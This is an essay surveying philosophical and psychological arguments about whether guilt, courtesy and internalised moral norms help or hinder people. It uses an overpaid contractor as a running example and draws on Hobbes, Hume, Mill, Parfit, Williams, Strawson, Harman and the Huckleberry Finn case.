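# Do Guilt, Courtesy and Other Internalised Moral Constraints Make Agents More or Less Effective?

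## What the dispute is about

Most people have internalised social rules, so they feel guilty after wronging someone and uneasy after being rude, even when nobody will punish them. Philosophers, economists and psychologists disagree about whether these constraints mostly make people give up opportunities and spend effort, or mostly earn them trust and make cooperation possible. A related dispute is whether people who feel little guilt could behave just as well by calculation alone.

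A contractor lays a kitchen floor for $4,000 and finds that the client has transferred $4,400. He keeps no records and will never notice. If she cared only about money, she would keep the extra $400. She may be stopped by the expectation that she would feel bad, which she weighs against the gain. If she keeps the money anyway, she may still feel guilty and take something off his next bill. If she decides to tell him, courtesy affects how she does it. Rather than say that he can't count, she writes that the transfer seems to have come to a little more than the invoice, and asks whether he would like the difference back or set against the tiling in spring. The polite message returns the same $400 as the blunt one would, without making him feel foolish.

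An internalised norm is a social rule that a person follows for its own sake and feels bad about breaking, even when no one would know. A person's conscience consists of their internalised moral norms and the feelings that enforce them. Guilt is the painful sense that a particular thing one did was wrong, and it usually prompts people to make amends. Courtesy covers the everyday norms of considerate speech and conduct, such as not imposing on, interrupting or humiliating others. Prosocial behaviour is conduct that benefits others or honours their trust, whatever its motive. A contractor who returned the $400 only because she feared a bad review would have behaved prosocially without acting from conscience.

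### How a rule gets inside a person

Children first encounter rules through what adults praise and scold them for. In *Beyond Homo Economicus*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2000) defines a social norm as a standard of behaviour that a group shares and its members understand as binding, usually backed by praise, blame or exclusion. People who have internalised the norm obey it regardless of those sanctions. How people come to internalise norms is contested.

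On one account, humans evolved psychological mechanisms specialised for norms. Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed a model of this kind in 2006. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes rejects the view in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2024) but still treats their model as the clearest statement of it. The model has two innate parts. An acquisition mechanism detects from other people's behaviour that a norm exists and infers its content. An execution mechanism stores the norm and motivates people to comply with it and to punish those who don't. Culture supplies the content, so one child learns that cousin marriage is forbidden and another that it is fine. In support, Sripada and Stich point out that every known society has norms, that many of these norms bear on survival and reproduction, that children act on norms early and without much teaching, and that adults comply even when they gain nothing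 by it, as when they tip in a restaurant they will never visit again.

Heyes accepts most of these facts but denies that they show inborn machinery. Reading is important too, yet nobody inherits a reading mechanism, and societies with similar problems may have found similar solutions. Her own account begins with kinds of learning that humans share with rats and birds. For example, a Victorian child stands when an adult comes in, and gets a smile. After enough repetitions, standing up in that setting feels pleasant in itself, and she no longer needs the smile. Later, largely through talk with adults and other children, she grasps that people *expect* this of her and learns to interpret a vague bad feeling as guilt. Guilt and shame then act as self-punishment, which makes her compliance depend less on enforcement by others.

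Some of the evidence favours Heyes. When people learn that their judgement of a face or a tune differs from the group's, the response occurs in brain areas that process punishments such as electric shocks, which suggests general-purpose learning. From about the age of three, children in China help those they have seen helping others, while German children do so from about five. The quality of 10- to 15-year-olds' conversations with parents and friends about moral questions predicts how their moral reasoning develops.

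The obvious objection is that even if norm psychology began as something children learned, selection should have favoured children who needed less teaching, until the trait became inborn. Heyes replies by looking at cases where this supposedly happened, such as the fear of snakes. She argues that in these cases genes have changed what catches our attention but not how we learn. This is an argument by analogy, and she presents her theory as a hypothesis to be tested against its rival.

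The disagreement bears only partly on the main question, because neither account shows whether the contractor herself benefits from her conscience. If selection among genes produced a norm psychology, having one probably benefited our ancestors on the whole. If Heyes is right, groups that thought about norms in ways that promoted cooperation passed their habits on to more people, and this could have benefited the group while some of its members lost out.

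### Guilt and the feelings next to it

Psychologists usually separate guilt from shame by what the feeling is about. *When style meets strategy* summarises the influential version, in which a guilty person thinks she did something bad and an ashamed person thinks she is a bad person. A guilty contractor thinks about the $400 and how to return it, while an ashamed one thinks she is a thief and may stop answering the client's calls. According to *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*, however, a guilty person sees herself as able and willing to do harm, while an ashamed person sees herself as unable to live up to her ideal. *A Comparison of the Social-Adaptive Perspective and Functionalist Perspective* describes findings in which shame, too, went with a wish to make reparations to a wronged group, so the distinction between act and self is a fair guide to what a person is thinking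 but a weaker guide to what she will do next.

Regret is easier to set apart, since one can regret a choice that hurt nobody else. In *An Experimental Decision-Making Paradigm to Distinguish Guilt and Regret*, Wagner, Handke and colleagues (2012) had volunteers choose between pairs of lotteries. The volunteers played half the rounds with their own money and half with money for a four-year-old girl who needed expensive medical treatment, to whom the researchers made a real donation at the end. After each round the volunteers saw what the other lottery would have paid and rated their feelings. Guilt was specific to choices made for the girl, whereas regret occurred in both kinds of round. The study was small (23 recruits, one of them excluded), but its results match earlier work in which people imagined leaving clothes on a bathroom floor and someone breaking a foot as a result. They expected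 much more guilt if the victim was their mother than if it was themselves, but about the same regret in either case.

Fear of punishment is harder to separate from guilt. The philosopher Edward Harcourt (2023), in *Shame, Guilt, and the "Morality System"*, describes taking one last boat trip in Venice after his pass had expired. He had no thought of the other passengers or the boat company's finances. He imagined that one person after another stepping aboard was a ticket inspector, although he had not seen an inspector in Venice. He insists that he felt guilt and not mere fear of detection, though one may doubt this, since his every thought was about being caught. The case is also awkward for anyone who ties guilt tightly to harming others. A cleaner test is to remove the risk of being caught, which should remove the fear but leave the guilt. The client in the contractor example never notices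 for this reason.

Evidence also suggests that most people follow the rules for reasons other than fear of punishment. Anderson cites research on Swiss taxpayers in which neither the chance of detection nor the size of the penalty predicted how much tax they evaded.

Guilt felt after a wrong can only prompt repair, whereas anticipated guilt can prevent the wrong. *Guilt, Shame and Academic Misconduct* reports an earlier finding by Curtis and colleagues that students who anticipated guilt and shame were less inclined to have someone else do their coursework, although the researchers measured intentions, not actual cheating. Guilt-proneness is the trait of expecting to feel guilty about a wrong. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires such as the Guilt and Shame Proneness Scale, whose respondents rate on a seven-point scale how likely they would be to react in the way described. In a sample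 item given in *Guilt Proneness and Shame Proneness Differentially Relate to Sex Disparity in Depression*, which is close to the contractor's case, you realise that a shop has given you too much change.

Proneness to guilt may also affect choices that involve no wrongdoing. In the lottery study, people prone to guilt more often picked the option with the smaller possible loss. This didn't lower their expected winnings, because the researchers had made them equal for both lotteries. Outside a laboratory, where the safer option may return less on average, such caution might cost them money.

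### Where courtesy and morality part

Many social norms, such as those of fashion (Anderson's example), have no moral content. FeldmanHall, Son and Heffner (2018), in *Norms and the Flexibility of Moral Action*, treat moral norms as the subset of social norms that govern conduct with good or bad outcomes for oneself and others. This subset includes "behave fairly" but not "do not chew gum at the table". Courtesy includes both kinds of norm. Which fork to use is pure convention, but humiliating a client in front of his family is discourteous and also harms him.

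A person can have either one without the other. The contractor could politely keep the $400, or return it with a rude lecture on bookkeeping. The two can also conflict. Anderson points out that it is considered rude to remark on other people's rudeness, so courtesy sometimes protects people who break the rules.

The feelings that enforce the two kinds of rule are related. *Moral Emotions and Moral Behavior* (Tangney, Stuewig and Mashek, 2007) groups embarrassment with shame and guilt as negative self-conscious emotions. One of Anderson's examples shows how closely courtesy and fairness can be connected. On a crowded train, a passenger leaves her seat to go to the toilet, and nobody takes it. The economist Robert Sugden's explanation is that anyone who took it would face the resentment of the whole carriage. Anderson replies that someone who shares this impartial resentment should be able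 to direct it at himself. If she is right, the standing passengers would leave the seat alone even if they could take it unseen.

### Effective at what?

Whether a conscience helps depends on the goal, which here can be the agent's own gain, the joint gain of everyone involved, or a moral aim.

As the case stands, the contractor herself gains most by keeping the money, because she is $400 richer and nobody will ever know. She would gain more by returning it if that impressed the client so much that he gave her a second job worth $600 in profit. Their joint gain is almost the same either way, because returning the money only moves $400 from her to him and takes her a few minutes to write to him. The total rises only if something further happens, for example if the two then trust each other enough to skip the lawyer on the next contract.

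If her moral aim is to deal honestly, she achieves it by returning the $400. If she is instead trying to raise as much as she can for a hospice, keeping the money and donating it brings that aim closer, and her guilt about the client hinders it. So a claim that guilt makes people "more effective" means little unless it specifies the aim.

### Four games

Economists study these conflicts with simple games played for real money. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the trust game, an investor decides how much of her $10 to send to a trustee. The experimenter multiplies that amount, here by four, and the trustee decides how much to send back. In the dictator game, one player divides $10 and the other has to take what he is given. The ultimatum game is the same except that the second player, called the responder, can reject the offer,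 in which case neither gets anything. The prisoner's dilemma payoffs below are a common textbook choice.

| Game | What happens | First player | Second player | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate | $3 | $3 | $6 |
| | Only the first defects | $5 | $0 | $5 |
| | Both defect | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| Trust game | Investor sends nothing | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| | Sends $10, trustee returns half | $20 | $20 | $40 |
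| | Sends $10, trustee returns nothing | $0 | $40 | $40 |
| Dictator game | First player gives nothing | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| | First player gives $3 | $7 | $3 | $10 |
| Ultimatum game | Responder accepts $2 | $8 | $2 | $10 |
| | Responder rejects $2 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting pays each player more whatever the other does ($5 rather than $3 if the other cooperates, $1 rather than $0 if the other defects), yet two defectors earn a third of what two cooperators earn. In the trust game, an investor who knows the trustee will keep everything sends nothing, so the trustee would gain if the investor believed his promise to act against his own interest later. Game theorists call this a commitment problem. The dictator game is closest to the case of the overpaid contractor, since generosity costs the giver money and leaves the total unchanged. In the ultimatum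 game, a norm of fairness can cost the players the whole $10 if it leads the second player to reject an offer, although the threat of rejection also pushes the first player to offer more.

Selfish players can have reason to cooperate when the game is repeated. Suppose one player uses tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. If the other player defects, he gains an extra $2 once. If both then go on defecting, he earns $1 a round instead of $3 and is behind after two such rounds. Anderson notes that tit-for-tat on both sides is an equilibrium (neither player does better by switching alone) if the game has no fixed end, the players have perfect information and they do not discount the future too steeply. Entirely selfish people can therefore cooperate for years, so their good behaviour is not evidence of a conscience.

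One-shot games between strangers are better evidence, because they leave no room for reputation or revenge. FeldmanHall and colleagues report that people typically still cooperate in them. Dictators give away about 28% of their money, and trustees return about half of the enlarged sum. But this may not show internalised norms at work, because the experimenter is always watching in a laboratory. Heyes cites studies in more natural settings where people seldom accepted a loss to punish a stranger's wrongdoing when they thought no one was watching. Her evidence concerns punishment, but generosity may also depend on being watched.

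### The opposing claims

One side holds that internalised norms are a handicap because people who have them turn down gains that others would take, spend effort on other people's feelings, and sometimes fail at a moral aim because a step towards it feels wrong. The other side holds that the same constraints are an asset because people follow them even when nobody is watching. On this view, the constraints make people worth trusting, help them avoid errors that calculation would miss, and make possible joint projects that would otherwise never start. People with strong psychopathic traits, which include callousness and little guilt, would therefore lack something useful.

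## Philosophical arguments about what a conscience costs and what it is worth

### The Foole and the sensible knave

In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes presents the case against always keeping one's word through a character he calls the Foole. The Foole argues that because each man has charge of his own survival and contentment, reason directs him to do whatever serves those ends. He should therefore keep his agreements when that benefits him and break them when it doesn't. The Foole agrees that breaking an agreement is unjust, but denies that injustice is always unreasonable.

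Hobbes's reply covers cases where a government can enforce the agreement or the other side has already done its part, as when a client has paid in full for a floor the contractor hasn't yet laid. Hobbes argues that everyone needs allies because nobody can defend himself alone. A man who breaks his word reveals that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. From then on, people will take him in, or keep him, only by mistake, and he can't reasonably count on that. If he prospers anyway, he has been lucky, and his choice was still unwise.

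Hobbes's argument against the Foole works only if others learn of the breach and if exclusion is ruinous. A Foole who cheats in secret reveals nothing, and a contractor who loses one client's goodwill is not usually ruined. The argument also gives the Foole a reason to be afraid rather than a conscience, and Hobbes recognised the difference. He thought few people would scorn to owe their comfort to fraud, and he did not count a man as righteous if only fear kept him honest.

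A century later David Hume described a cleverer cheat in the conclusion of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). The "sensible knave" accepts that honesty is the best policy as a general rule, and that no society could survive without respect for property, but he takes advantage of the exceptions. His argument has three premises: a single breach does society no considerable harm, some breaches bring in more than they risk, and he can tell which ones those are. If all three are true, people with a conscience are worse off by whatever they turn down and the knave would take, which is $400 for the contractor.

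Hume and Hobbes didn't think courtesy raised the same problem. Hume thought it unnecessary to prove that good manners benefit the people who have them, because vanity alone makes people want others to welcome them. Hobbes made it a law of nature to show no hatred or contempt by word, look or gesture, since most men would sooner risk their lives than leave an insult unavenged. He compared a person who won't accommodate others to a misshapen stone that builders throw away because it takes up too much room. These are reasons to behave politely but not to feel uneasy about rudeness, since a charming swindler gets the same benefits.

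### Peace of mind

Hume admits that anyone who finds the knave's reasoning persuasive will be hard to answer. But he argues that honest people feel an aversion to treachery that no profit can outweigh, and that they value being able to look back on their own conduct with satisfaction. In his view, even a successful knave has given up that satisfaction for "worthless toys and gewgaws". Hume adds that many knaves fail. They plan to cheat moderately and in secret, then meet a temptation too big to resist, and lose their reputation and all future trust.

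In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill called guilt the internal sanction of morality, meaning the pain that follows a breach of duty. He distinguished it from the external sanctions, which are the hope of favour and the fear of displeasure from other people or from God. He wrote that in someone with a well-developed conscience, this pain makes a serious wrong feel impossible. If guilt would trouble the contractor as much as losing $500, keeping the client's $400 leaves her the equivalent of $100 worse off, even though nobody finds out.

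This explains why honest people stay honest, but it can't show that they are better off for having a conscience. Without one, the contractor would be $400 richer and feel no guilt, but as it is she must either give up the money or keep it and feel bad. Guilt is a drawback of having a conscience, so it can't also be the benefit. Mill conceded part of this when he said that the internal sanction doesn't restrain people who lack the feeling, and that only external sanctions can.

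Hume's appeal to peace of mind is a stronger argument, provided that peace of mind is a satisfaction the knave lacks rather than just the absence of a pain he never feels. Just before he introduces the knave, Hume imagines a man with full power to shape his own temperament. Hume thinks this man would choose benevolence because kindness is pleasant to feel and remember, and because other people wish a kind man well. We need this kind of comparison, between lives with and without a conscience, to find out whether a conscience benefits its owner. But Hume makes the comparison for kindness, and in the next paragraph he allows that justice may be an exception.

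### When the knave misjudges his chances

The knave's third premise, that he can recognise the safe opportunities, is the easiest to attack. Suppose he gains 100 whenever he cheats and loses 10,000 if he is caught. If *p* is the chance of being caught, he gains 100 − 10,000*p* on average, which is positive only when *p* is below 1%. Now suppose the true chance is 2% but he judges it to be 0.5%. He cheats because he expects to gain 50 on average, but he actually loses 100 on average.

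This can happen even if his guesses are right on average. Say the true chance is always 2%, and he guesses 0.5% half the time and 3.5% the other half. He cheats only when he guesses low, and each time he loses 100 on average. When he guesses high, he leaves the money alone and gains nothing, so his high guesses don't make up for the losses. If the bargain is usually bad, as it is here, a person who acts on his estimates only when they look favourable will mostly act on the wrong ones.

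Still, the argument doesn't show that honesty beats cheating in general. Suppose half the knave's opportunities carry a risk of only 0.2%, which makes each worth 80 on average, while the other half carry the 2% risk and lose him 100 each on average. If he tells them apart perfectly, he earns an average of 40 per opportunity. If he can't tell them apart and always cheats, he loses an average of 10. As long as he takes all the safer opportunities, he can mistake almost four in five of the riskier ones for safe and still do better than someone who never cheats.

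The size of the penalty matters as much as the knave's skill at judging risk. If the penalty for discovery is only 1,000, cheating is profitable on average at any risk below 10%, and a knave who mistakes a 2% risk for 0.5% still gains 80 on average. Hobbes could be so confident in his answer to the Foole because he assumed the penalty was death.

Guilt can act as a margin of safety here. If the prospect of feeling guilty weighs 60 with the knave, he cheats only when he puts the risk below 0.4%, so his mistaken guess of 0.5% no longer leads him to cheat. Whenever that guess is correct, he forgoes an average gain of 50. A calculating knave could adopt the same margin without guilt by refusing every risk he puts above 0.4%, but the greed that led him to guess low might also lead him to think the margin too cautious this time. Guilt is harder to reason away because it doesn't depend on his estimate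 of the odds, although people do find excuses for themselves.

The contractor's case looks so favourable to cheating partly because readers know that the client never notices. The contractor has to guess whether the client will notice, and the client may have an accountant who could catch the cheating.

### Norms that take no account of results

The social theorist Jon Elster attributes the cost to the way social norms require an act without regard to its outcome. In *The Cement of Society* (1989), he contrasts this with rationality, which recommends an act to someone who wants a certain result. Elsewhere he gives the example of a man who would mow his own lawn rather than pay more than a small sum to have it done, yet would refuse twice that sum to mow a neighbour's lawn of the same size. Given the value he puts on his own time, the man is turning down a good offer.

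His more serious example is wage bargaining in which one union believes in equal pay for equal work and another believes in equal pay for everybody. If they cared only about money, they would have reason to compromise before a long strike used up the money they were arguing over. If both are sincere, each regards the other's proposal as unjust, and the talks may fail.

Elster's conclusion, that following a norm regardless of results will sometimes bring worse results, is hard to deny. But people would do better to choose by results each time only if they chose accurately and nobody treated them differently for being people who choose that way. If the miscalculation argument is right, the first condition fails. The philosopher David Gauthier and the economist Robert Frank reject the second. In *Virtue is a grace*, Ridley (1996) explains Frank's view that feelings such as guilt let partners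 trust each other enough to start a business, which two pure calculators would never do. Neither reply helps the unions much, because the sincerity that makes each side trustworthy also makes a settlement harder to reach.

### Guilt as a way of hurting oneself

Friedrich Nietzsche objected to the pain of guilt itself. In the second essay of *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), he assumes that humans have strong instincts for hostility and cruelty, and that an instinct with no outward release turns inward. He argues that when organised society used punishment to stop people from acting on these instincts against one another, they began to attack themselves, like a caged animal that rubs itself raw on the bars. He calls the result bad conscience. If he is right, guilt is aggression turned inward for lack of another target, and people gain nothing by suffering from it.

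Even if the history is right, it doesn't settle what guilt is worth now. Nietzsche warns in the same essay that a thing's origin and its present use are different, and he calls bad conscience an illness in the way pregnancy is one, meaning that something may come of it. The second premise is also a psychological claim that needs evidence, and Heyes's account, in which children learn to interpret a vague bad feeling as guilt, doesn't rely on it. The theory also doesn't fit the contractor very well, because her guilt eases once she has taken $400 off the next bill, and there is no reason an appetite for cruelty would ease at that point. The theory fits better with guilt that continues after the person has repaired the harm, or when no repair is possible.

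Nate Soares argues against this lingering kind of guilt in *Replacing Guilt*, a series of essays for people who want to do good and use guilt to motivate themselves. He describes a night when his girlfriend was due at his home at nine, but an earlier engagement kept him out until eleven and he had no convenient moment to phone her. He came home to find her worried. The realisation felt like a punch in the gut, he says, and he could also have felt regret for days afterwards. That first reaction was useful because it made him see at once that her anxiety had been far worse than the awkwardness of a phone call, but days of regret would have taught him nothing more. Soares argues that people who keep repeating a wrong despite feeling guilty aren't learning from the guilt and should try something else.

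Soares considers two replies. Some people fear that without guilt they would do horrible things. He thinks this unlikely, because their reasons for not doing those things would remain. Others say that the person they hurt needs to see them suffer for a while. He grants that a quick recovery can unsettle people, but accepts this in order to move on faster.

Soares's position is milder than the title of the series suggests. The punch in the gut is itself guilt, so he is recommending brief guilt. The philosopher Gilbert Harman goes further and argues that a person can be moral with no guilt at all. Soares's first reply is convincing for readers who already care about other people, and he writes for those readers, but it gives the sensible knave no reason to behave. His second reply may give too little weight to the injured person's point of view, since an apology from someone who has visibly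 recovered within a minute is easy to give and hard to tell from an insincere one. His evidence is his own experience and that of people he has advised, which can't show how often lingering guilt prevents a second offence.

### Dispositions that nobody recalculates

The miscalculation argument applies to moral aims as well as selfish ones. A contractor who wants to do as much good as possible could ask, for every invoice, whether the money would do more good at the hospice than with the client. She would often lack the facts to answer, and would be tempted to conclude whatever suited what she already wanted to do. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, have therefore argued that people who want good results should usually not aim at them directly.

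In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare distinguishes two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles, such as "return what isn't yours", which they learned early and feel bad about breaking. At the critical level, when they have time and information, they work out which principles would do the most good if people absorbed them thoroughly. Only a being with unlimited knowledge and no bias could do all its moral thinking at the critical level, so Hare wants people to hold their intuitive principles firmly. He accepts that they will feel some compunction even on the rare occasions when breaking one is right.

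Peter Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, describes a "sophisticated consequentialist", who is committed to living in the way that does the most good but not to thinking about the most good when making decisions. His example is Juan, who works in a different city from his wife and sees her only every other week. One week she sounds low and he makes an extra trip, although the fare could have helped pay for a well in a drought-stricken village. Juan goes because he loves her. He would change his way of life if he came to believe it was morally indefensible, but he doesn't evaluate each visit that way. The trip may still have been wrong by consequentialist standards, but Railton argues that a man who could have stayed home and sent the money might have been colder and done less good over his lifetime.

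Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), extends the point to self-interest. He calls a theory indirectly self-defeating if people achieve the aims it gives them less well by trying to achieve them. In one of his examples, Kate cares above all about writing good books, and she works until she is exhausted and miserable. She would be happier this month if she eased off, but she could do that only if she cared much less about the books, and then she would find her work boring and be worse off overall. Such cases show that a person who accepts the theory that each person should pursue his own interest may have reason to acquire other motives. Parfit doesn't think they refute the theory.

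So a knave might, for purely selfish reasons, want to become someone to whom cheating doesn't occur. He would give up some gains that really were safe in order to avoid those that only seemed safe. This is the best answer to him so far because he doesn't need to have a conscience already to accept it, though it assumes that the disposition would benefit him overall and that he can acquire it.

Bernard Williams objected that nobody can comfortably hold both halves of such a view. In *The point of view of the universe* (2009), a posthumously reprinted essay on the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, he argues that utilitarian theory separates the justification of a person's dispositions from the dispositions themselves, which make up much of who that person is. The honest contractor returns the $400 because it belongs to the client, but as a theorist she believes that her attachment to returning other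 people's money is a device for producing good results. If she remembers the theory while she is holding the money, she can ask whether this is one of the exceptions, which puts her back in the knave's position. If she can't remember it, the theory no longer guides her. Williams also saw a risk that an elite would know the real justification while the public had only the habits. In *A critique of utilitarianism* (1973), he had similarly suggested that if utilitarianism works best when nobody thinks in its terms, it may vanish from practical life.

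Some of this seems overstated. A driver who waits at a red light on an empty road still knows what traffic lights are for. People can know a rule's purpose without reconsidering the rule each time, especially if breaking it would make them uneasy, and preventing that reconsideration may be one use of guilt. The objection has more force for close relationships. Williams complained elsewhere that a man who saves his drowning wife both because she is his wife and because morality permits it has had "one thought too many". Railton can reply that Juan doesn't have the extra thought. Cocking and Oakley (1995) answer that removing it isn't enough, because the problem is the disposition that governs the relationship. On their view, someone who would end a friendship once it stopped being for the best isn't fully a friend, even if the question never arises. *The Alienation Objection*, an introductory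 essay on utilitarianism, replies instead that a utilitarian cares about each particular person directly, and that this concern is already part of caring about the general good.

A client has less reason than a friend to mind that someone's commitment is conditional. He can trust a contractor with his kitchen if she would give up honesty only after discovering that honest dealing does more harm than good.

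### Huckleberry Finn and the content of a conscience

The arguments so far depend on a person's internalised norms being decent. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) uses Mark Twain's novel to show what happens when they aren't. Huck, a boy from slave-owning Missouri, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from his owner, Miss Watson. As they near free territory, Huck's conscience begins to torment him. He thinks that Miss Watson never harmed him and that he is helping to rob her. He decides to turn Jim in, feels relieved, and sets off by canoe to do it. Two men hunting for runaways ask whether his companion is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth, finds that he can't, and says "He's white". Afterwards he feels bad because he believes he did wrong out of weakness.

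Huck's norm meets the definition of an internalised one because he condemns himself on a raft, with no neighbour there to blame him. Bennett points out that all of Huck's reasons favour obeying his conscience. Only his sympathy for his friend Jim opposes it, and he never turns that feeling into an argument. If Huck had been more prone to guilt, he would probably have handed Jim over. Mill had allowed for such cases when he wrote that training can give almost any rule, however absurd or mischievous, the authority of conscience.

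Bennett also discusses two real people. The eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards held that sinners deserve eternal torment, and apparently felt no pity that might have made him doubt it. Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, called the murder of the Jews a heavy duty and praised SS men who had stayed "decent fellows" while carrying it out. He suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his physician put down to inner conflict. Bennett thinks Himmler felt some human sympathy but overrode it on principle. His distress didn't save anybody, because he saw it as part of the burden he had to bear.

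Huck Finn decides to give up on morality and do whatever comes handiest. Bennett thinks this is a mistake, even though Huck's sympathies are kinder than his principles. People sometimes have to act against their immediate feelings, for example when a mother's sick child screams at the sight of the doctor. Principles also carry people through periods of anger, meanness or depression, when their sympathies are weak. Bennett would keep the principles and test them against sympathy, but he doesn't promise that sympathy will always win.

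Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, doubts that sympathy can keep conscience in check. When Jim is held prisoner in a cabin, Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer could easily free him, but Tom spends three weeks staging an escape like those in adventure novels. The boys fill the cabin with rats, snakes and spiders, and hide a piece of brass candlestick in Jim's food, which damages his teeth. Huck raises practical difficulties with some of Tom's plans, but shows no concern for Jim and is pleased with how well the candlestick worked. Clarke finds the same limits in the episode on the raft. When Jim says he may get someone to steal his children out of slavery, Huck feels for their owner, a man he has never met, and not at all for the children. Huck's sympathies come from the same upbringing as his conscience, so they are a poor check on it.

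Clarke puts more trust in conscious moral deliberation. Huck is capable of some, since he strongly disapproves of sales that split up enslaved families, which his society allows. But when he deliberated on the raft, he concluded that he should betray Jim, and only sympathy stopped him. Deliberation and sympathy can each go wrong, it seems, in ways the other sometimes corrects. Neither helps much when a person's whole community shares the mistake.

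### What argument can settle

Some of these disputes can be settled without evidence. If a theft is certain to stay secret and the thief feels no remorse, he ends up richer, whatever the general merits of honesty. He may still have good reason to be the kind of person who wouldn't have stolen, because a policy can be worth having even if it sometimes leaves him worse off. A stronger conscience makes people more likely to follow the norms they have, but that doesn't by itself make them better at achieving a moral aim. Huck Finn's norms, for example, included returning Jim to slavery.

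Most of the remaining arguments depend on empirical questions. The miscalculation argument depends on how often people who cheat because they think it is safe are found out, and on how much this harms them. Hume's appeal to peace of mind assumes that people who feel little guilt lack a satisfaction that others have. Soares would be mistaken if people who get over their guilt quickly repeated their wrongs more often than those who brood. Parfit's solution is available to the knave only if an adult can acquire a settled aversion to cheating because having one would benefit him.

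## Philosophical arguments about acting well without a conscience

Parfit's solution requires the sensible knave to acquire something like a conscience, but he may not need one if people can behave well without it. The hardest case is someone who sees other people as systems to manage, much as a heating engineer sees a boiler. She learns what keeps them running smoothly, including politeness, and might treat them very well for that reason, but it is less clear that anyone could rely on her to keep doing so.

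### The objective attitude

P. F. Strawson described this way of seeing people in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). He contrasted it with what he called reactive attitudes, the feelings people have towards those they are involved with. The philosopher Scott Anderson summarises the main ones in *Rationalizing Indirect Guilt* (2008). Someone who suffers a harm resents whoever caused it, and an onlooker feels indignant. The person who caused it feels guilt, which includes a sense that others would be right to resent her. Anyone who has one of these feelings assumes that she can answer for what she did.

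Someone who takes the objective attitude sets that assumption aside and treats the other person as something to handle, train, cure or avoid. Strawson thought this often suited dealings with small children and people with severe mental illness, but he pointed out that anyone can adopt it for a time towards an ordinary adult, to rest from the strain of involvement, to help make policy, or out of curiosity. The contractor takes this attitude when a client shouts at her about dust. She tells herself that he has slept badly and that people calm down if you lower your voice, so she lowers hers. She would probably do worse if she took offence.

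Strawson allowed that the objective attitude could include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude, forgiveness, or the love that two adults feel for each other as equals. A person who takes a wholly objective view of someone can fight him or negotiate with him, but she can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him. Taking that view of everybody permanently would isolate her from other people, and Strawson doubted that a human being could keep it up.

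The people she dealt with would lose something too. Suppose the client objects to the colour of the grout. A contractor who reasons with him accepts that he might be right, while one who manages him looks for anything, true or false, that will make him stop objecting. Even if she always tells him the truth, she does so only because it works, which gives him a reason to doubt her reliability. That doesn't show she will treat him badly. If her aims are kind, he may end up with a better kitchen than he would get from a touchy contractor who argues in good faith.

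On Strawson's view, a person who took the objective attitude to everyone would feel no guilt, because she would not see herself as answerable to anybody. But that doesn't mean everyone who feels no guilt takes that attitude. Someone might feel none and still listen to objections, apologise and keep promises.

### Harman's people without guilt

Gilbert Harman thinks that some moral people don't feel guilt. In *Guilt-Free Morality* (2009), he considers several reasons for tying morality to guilt, including the idea that moral motivation is partly a wish to avoid feeling guilty. To test them, he needs to say what guilt is. In his example, a psychopath called Mary steals a library book, believes that she has done wrong, and doesn't care. If that belief were enough for guilt, everyone who knew they had done wrong would feel guilty by definition, so Harman requires that the feeling be painful.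 He also separates guilt from regret, and notes that some accounts of guilt add humiliation, self-punishment, or the thought that one deserves punishment.

Harman argues that admirable people can do without guilt of this kind. When they make a moral mistake, they regret it, apologise, try to make amends, and sincerely promise not to do it again. He accepts that the person they wronged may stay angrier than if they had shown guilt, because a guilty person takes over some of the anger and directs it at herself. But he thinks honest people wouldn't fake guilt to placate anyone.

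One decent person who never felt guilt would be enough to refute the claim that morality requires it, and Harman apparently offers himself as an example. His report is hard to check because people draw the line between regret and guilt in different places. If the contractor keeps the client's $400, winces whenever she remembers it and wants to pay it back, she feels bad about breaking a norm that nobody enforces, so she has internalised it, whether she calls the feeling guilt or regret. On that reading, Harman has shown that good people don't need to punish themselves, which is close to what Soares recommends.

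Scott Anderson concedes much to Harman. He says that part of guilt resembles a judgement ("I wronged him") and the rest is painful and hard to control. Simply believing one had wronged someone would provide the same information without making anyone overcautious or self-obsessed, so it isn't obvious why anybody should want to feel guilt. Anderson says that if Harman describes himself accurately, guilt can at most help people act morally.

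Anderson begins his reply with the kinds of guilt that seem least reasonable. People feel guilty about harm they caused while acting for the best, about what their group has done, and about surviving when others died. They have made no mistake and often have nothing to repair. Anderson suggests that these feelings may still point to a real ethical failure, sometimes one that people can fix only together, by changing a law or an institution. For example, a nurse may feel guilty because a patient died on a night when she had fourteen patients to look after. She did nothing wrong, but her guilt may lead her to ask why she had so many.

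This makes guilt useful if the feeling comes before the belief. A nurse who already knows that her hospital understaffs its wards learns nothing from feeling guilty. If she doesn't know, she may learn something from the guilt, or she may wrongly conclude that she is a bad nurse. So Anderson gives a reason to take guilt seriously when it occurs, but doesn't prove that the people Harman describes are missing something they need.

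### Answering to other people

Dill and Darwall offer a stronger challenge to Harman in *Moral Psychology as Accountability* by distinguishing what would be best from what a person owes. Suppose an act would do more good than any alternative but would probably kill the person who did it. Two people could agree that the act would be best and still disagree about whether she would be wrong to refuse. So "wrong" must mean more than "not the best". Dill and Darwall think it means that others could justifiably blame her if she refused without an excuse. They take blaming someone to be demanding that she hold herself accountable. They compare blame to an invitation with an RSVP because it calls for a reply, which contempt does not.

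On this account, conscience is the motive to hold oneself to the demands that others could legitimately make. Before she acts, a person with a conscience aims to meet those demands. If she does wrong, she accepts that she is to blame, feels it as well as believing it, and commits herself to the standard she broke. Often she also admits what she did, compensates the victim, and shows that she will behave differently in future.

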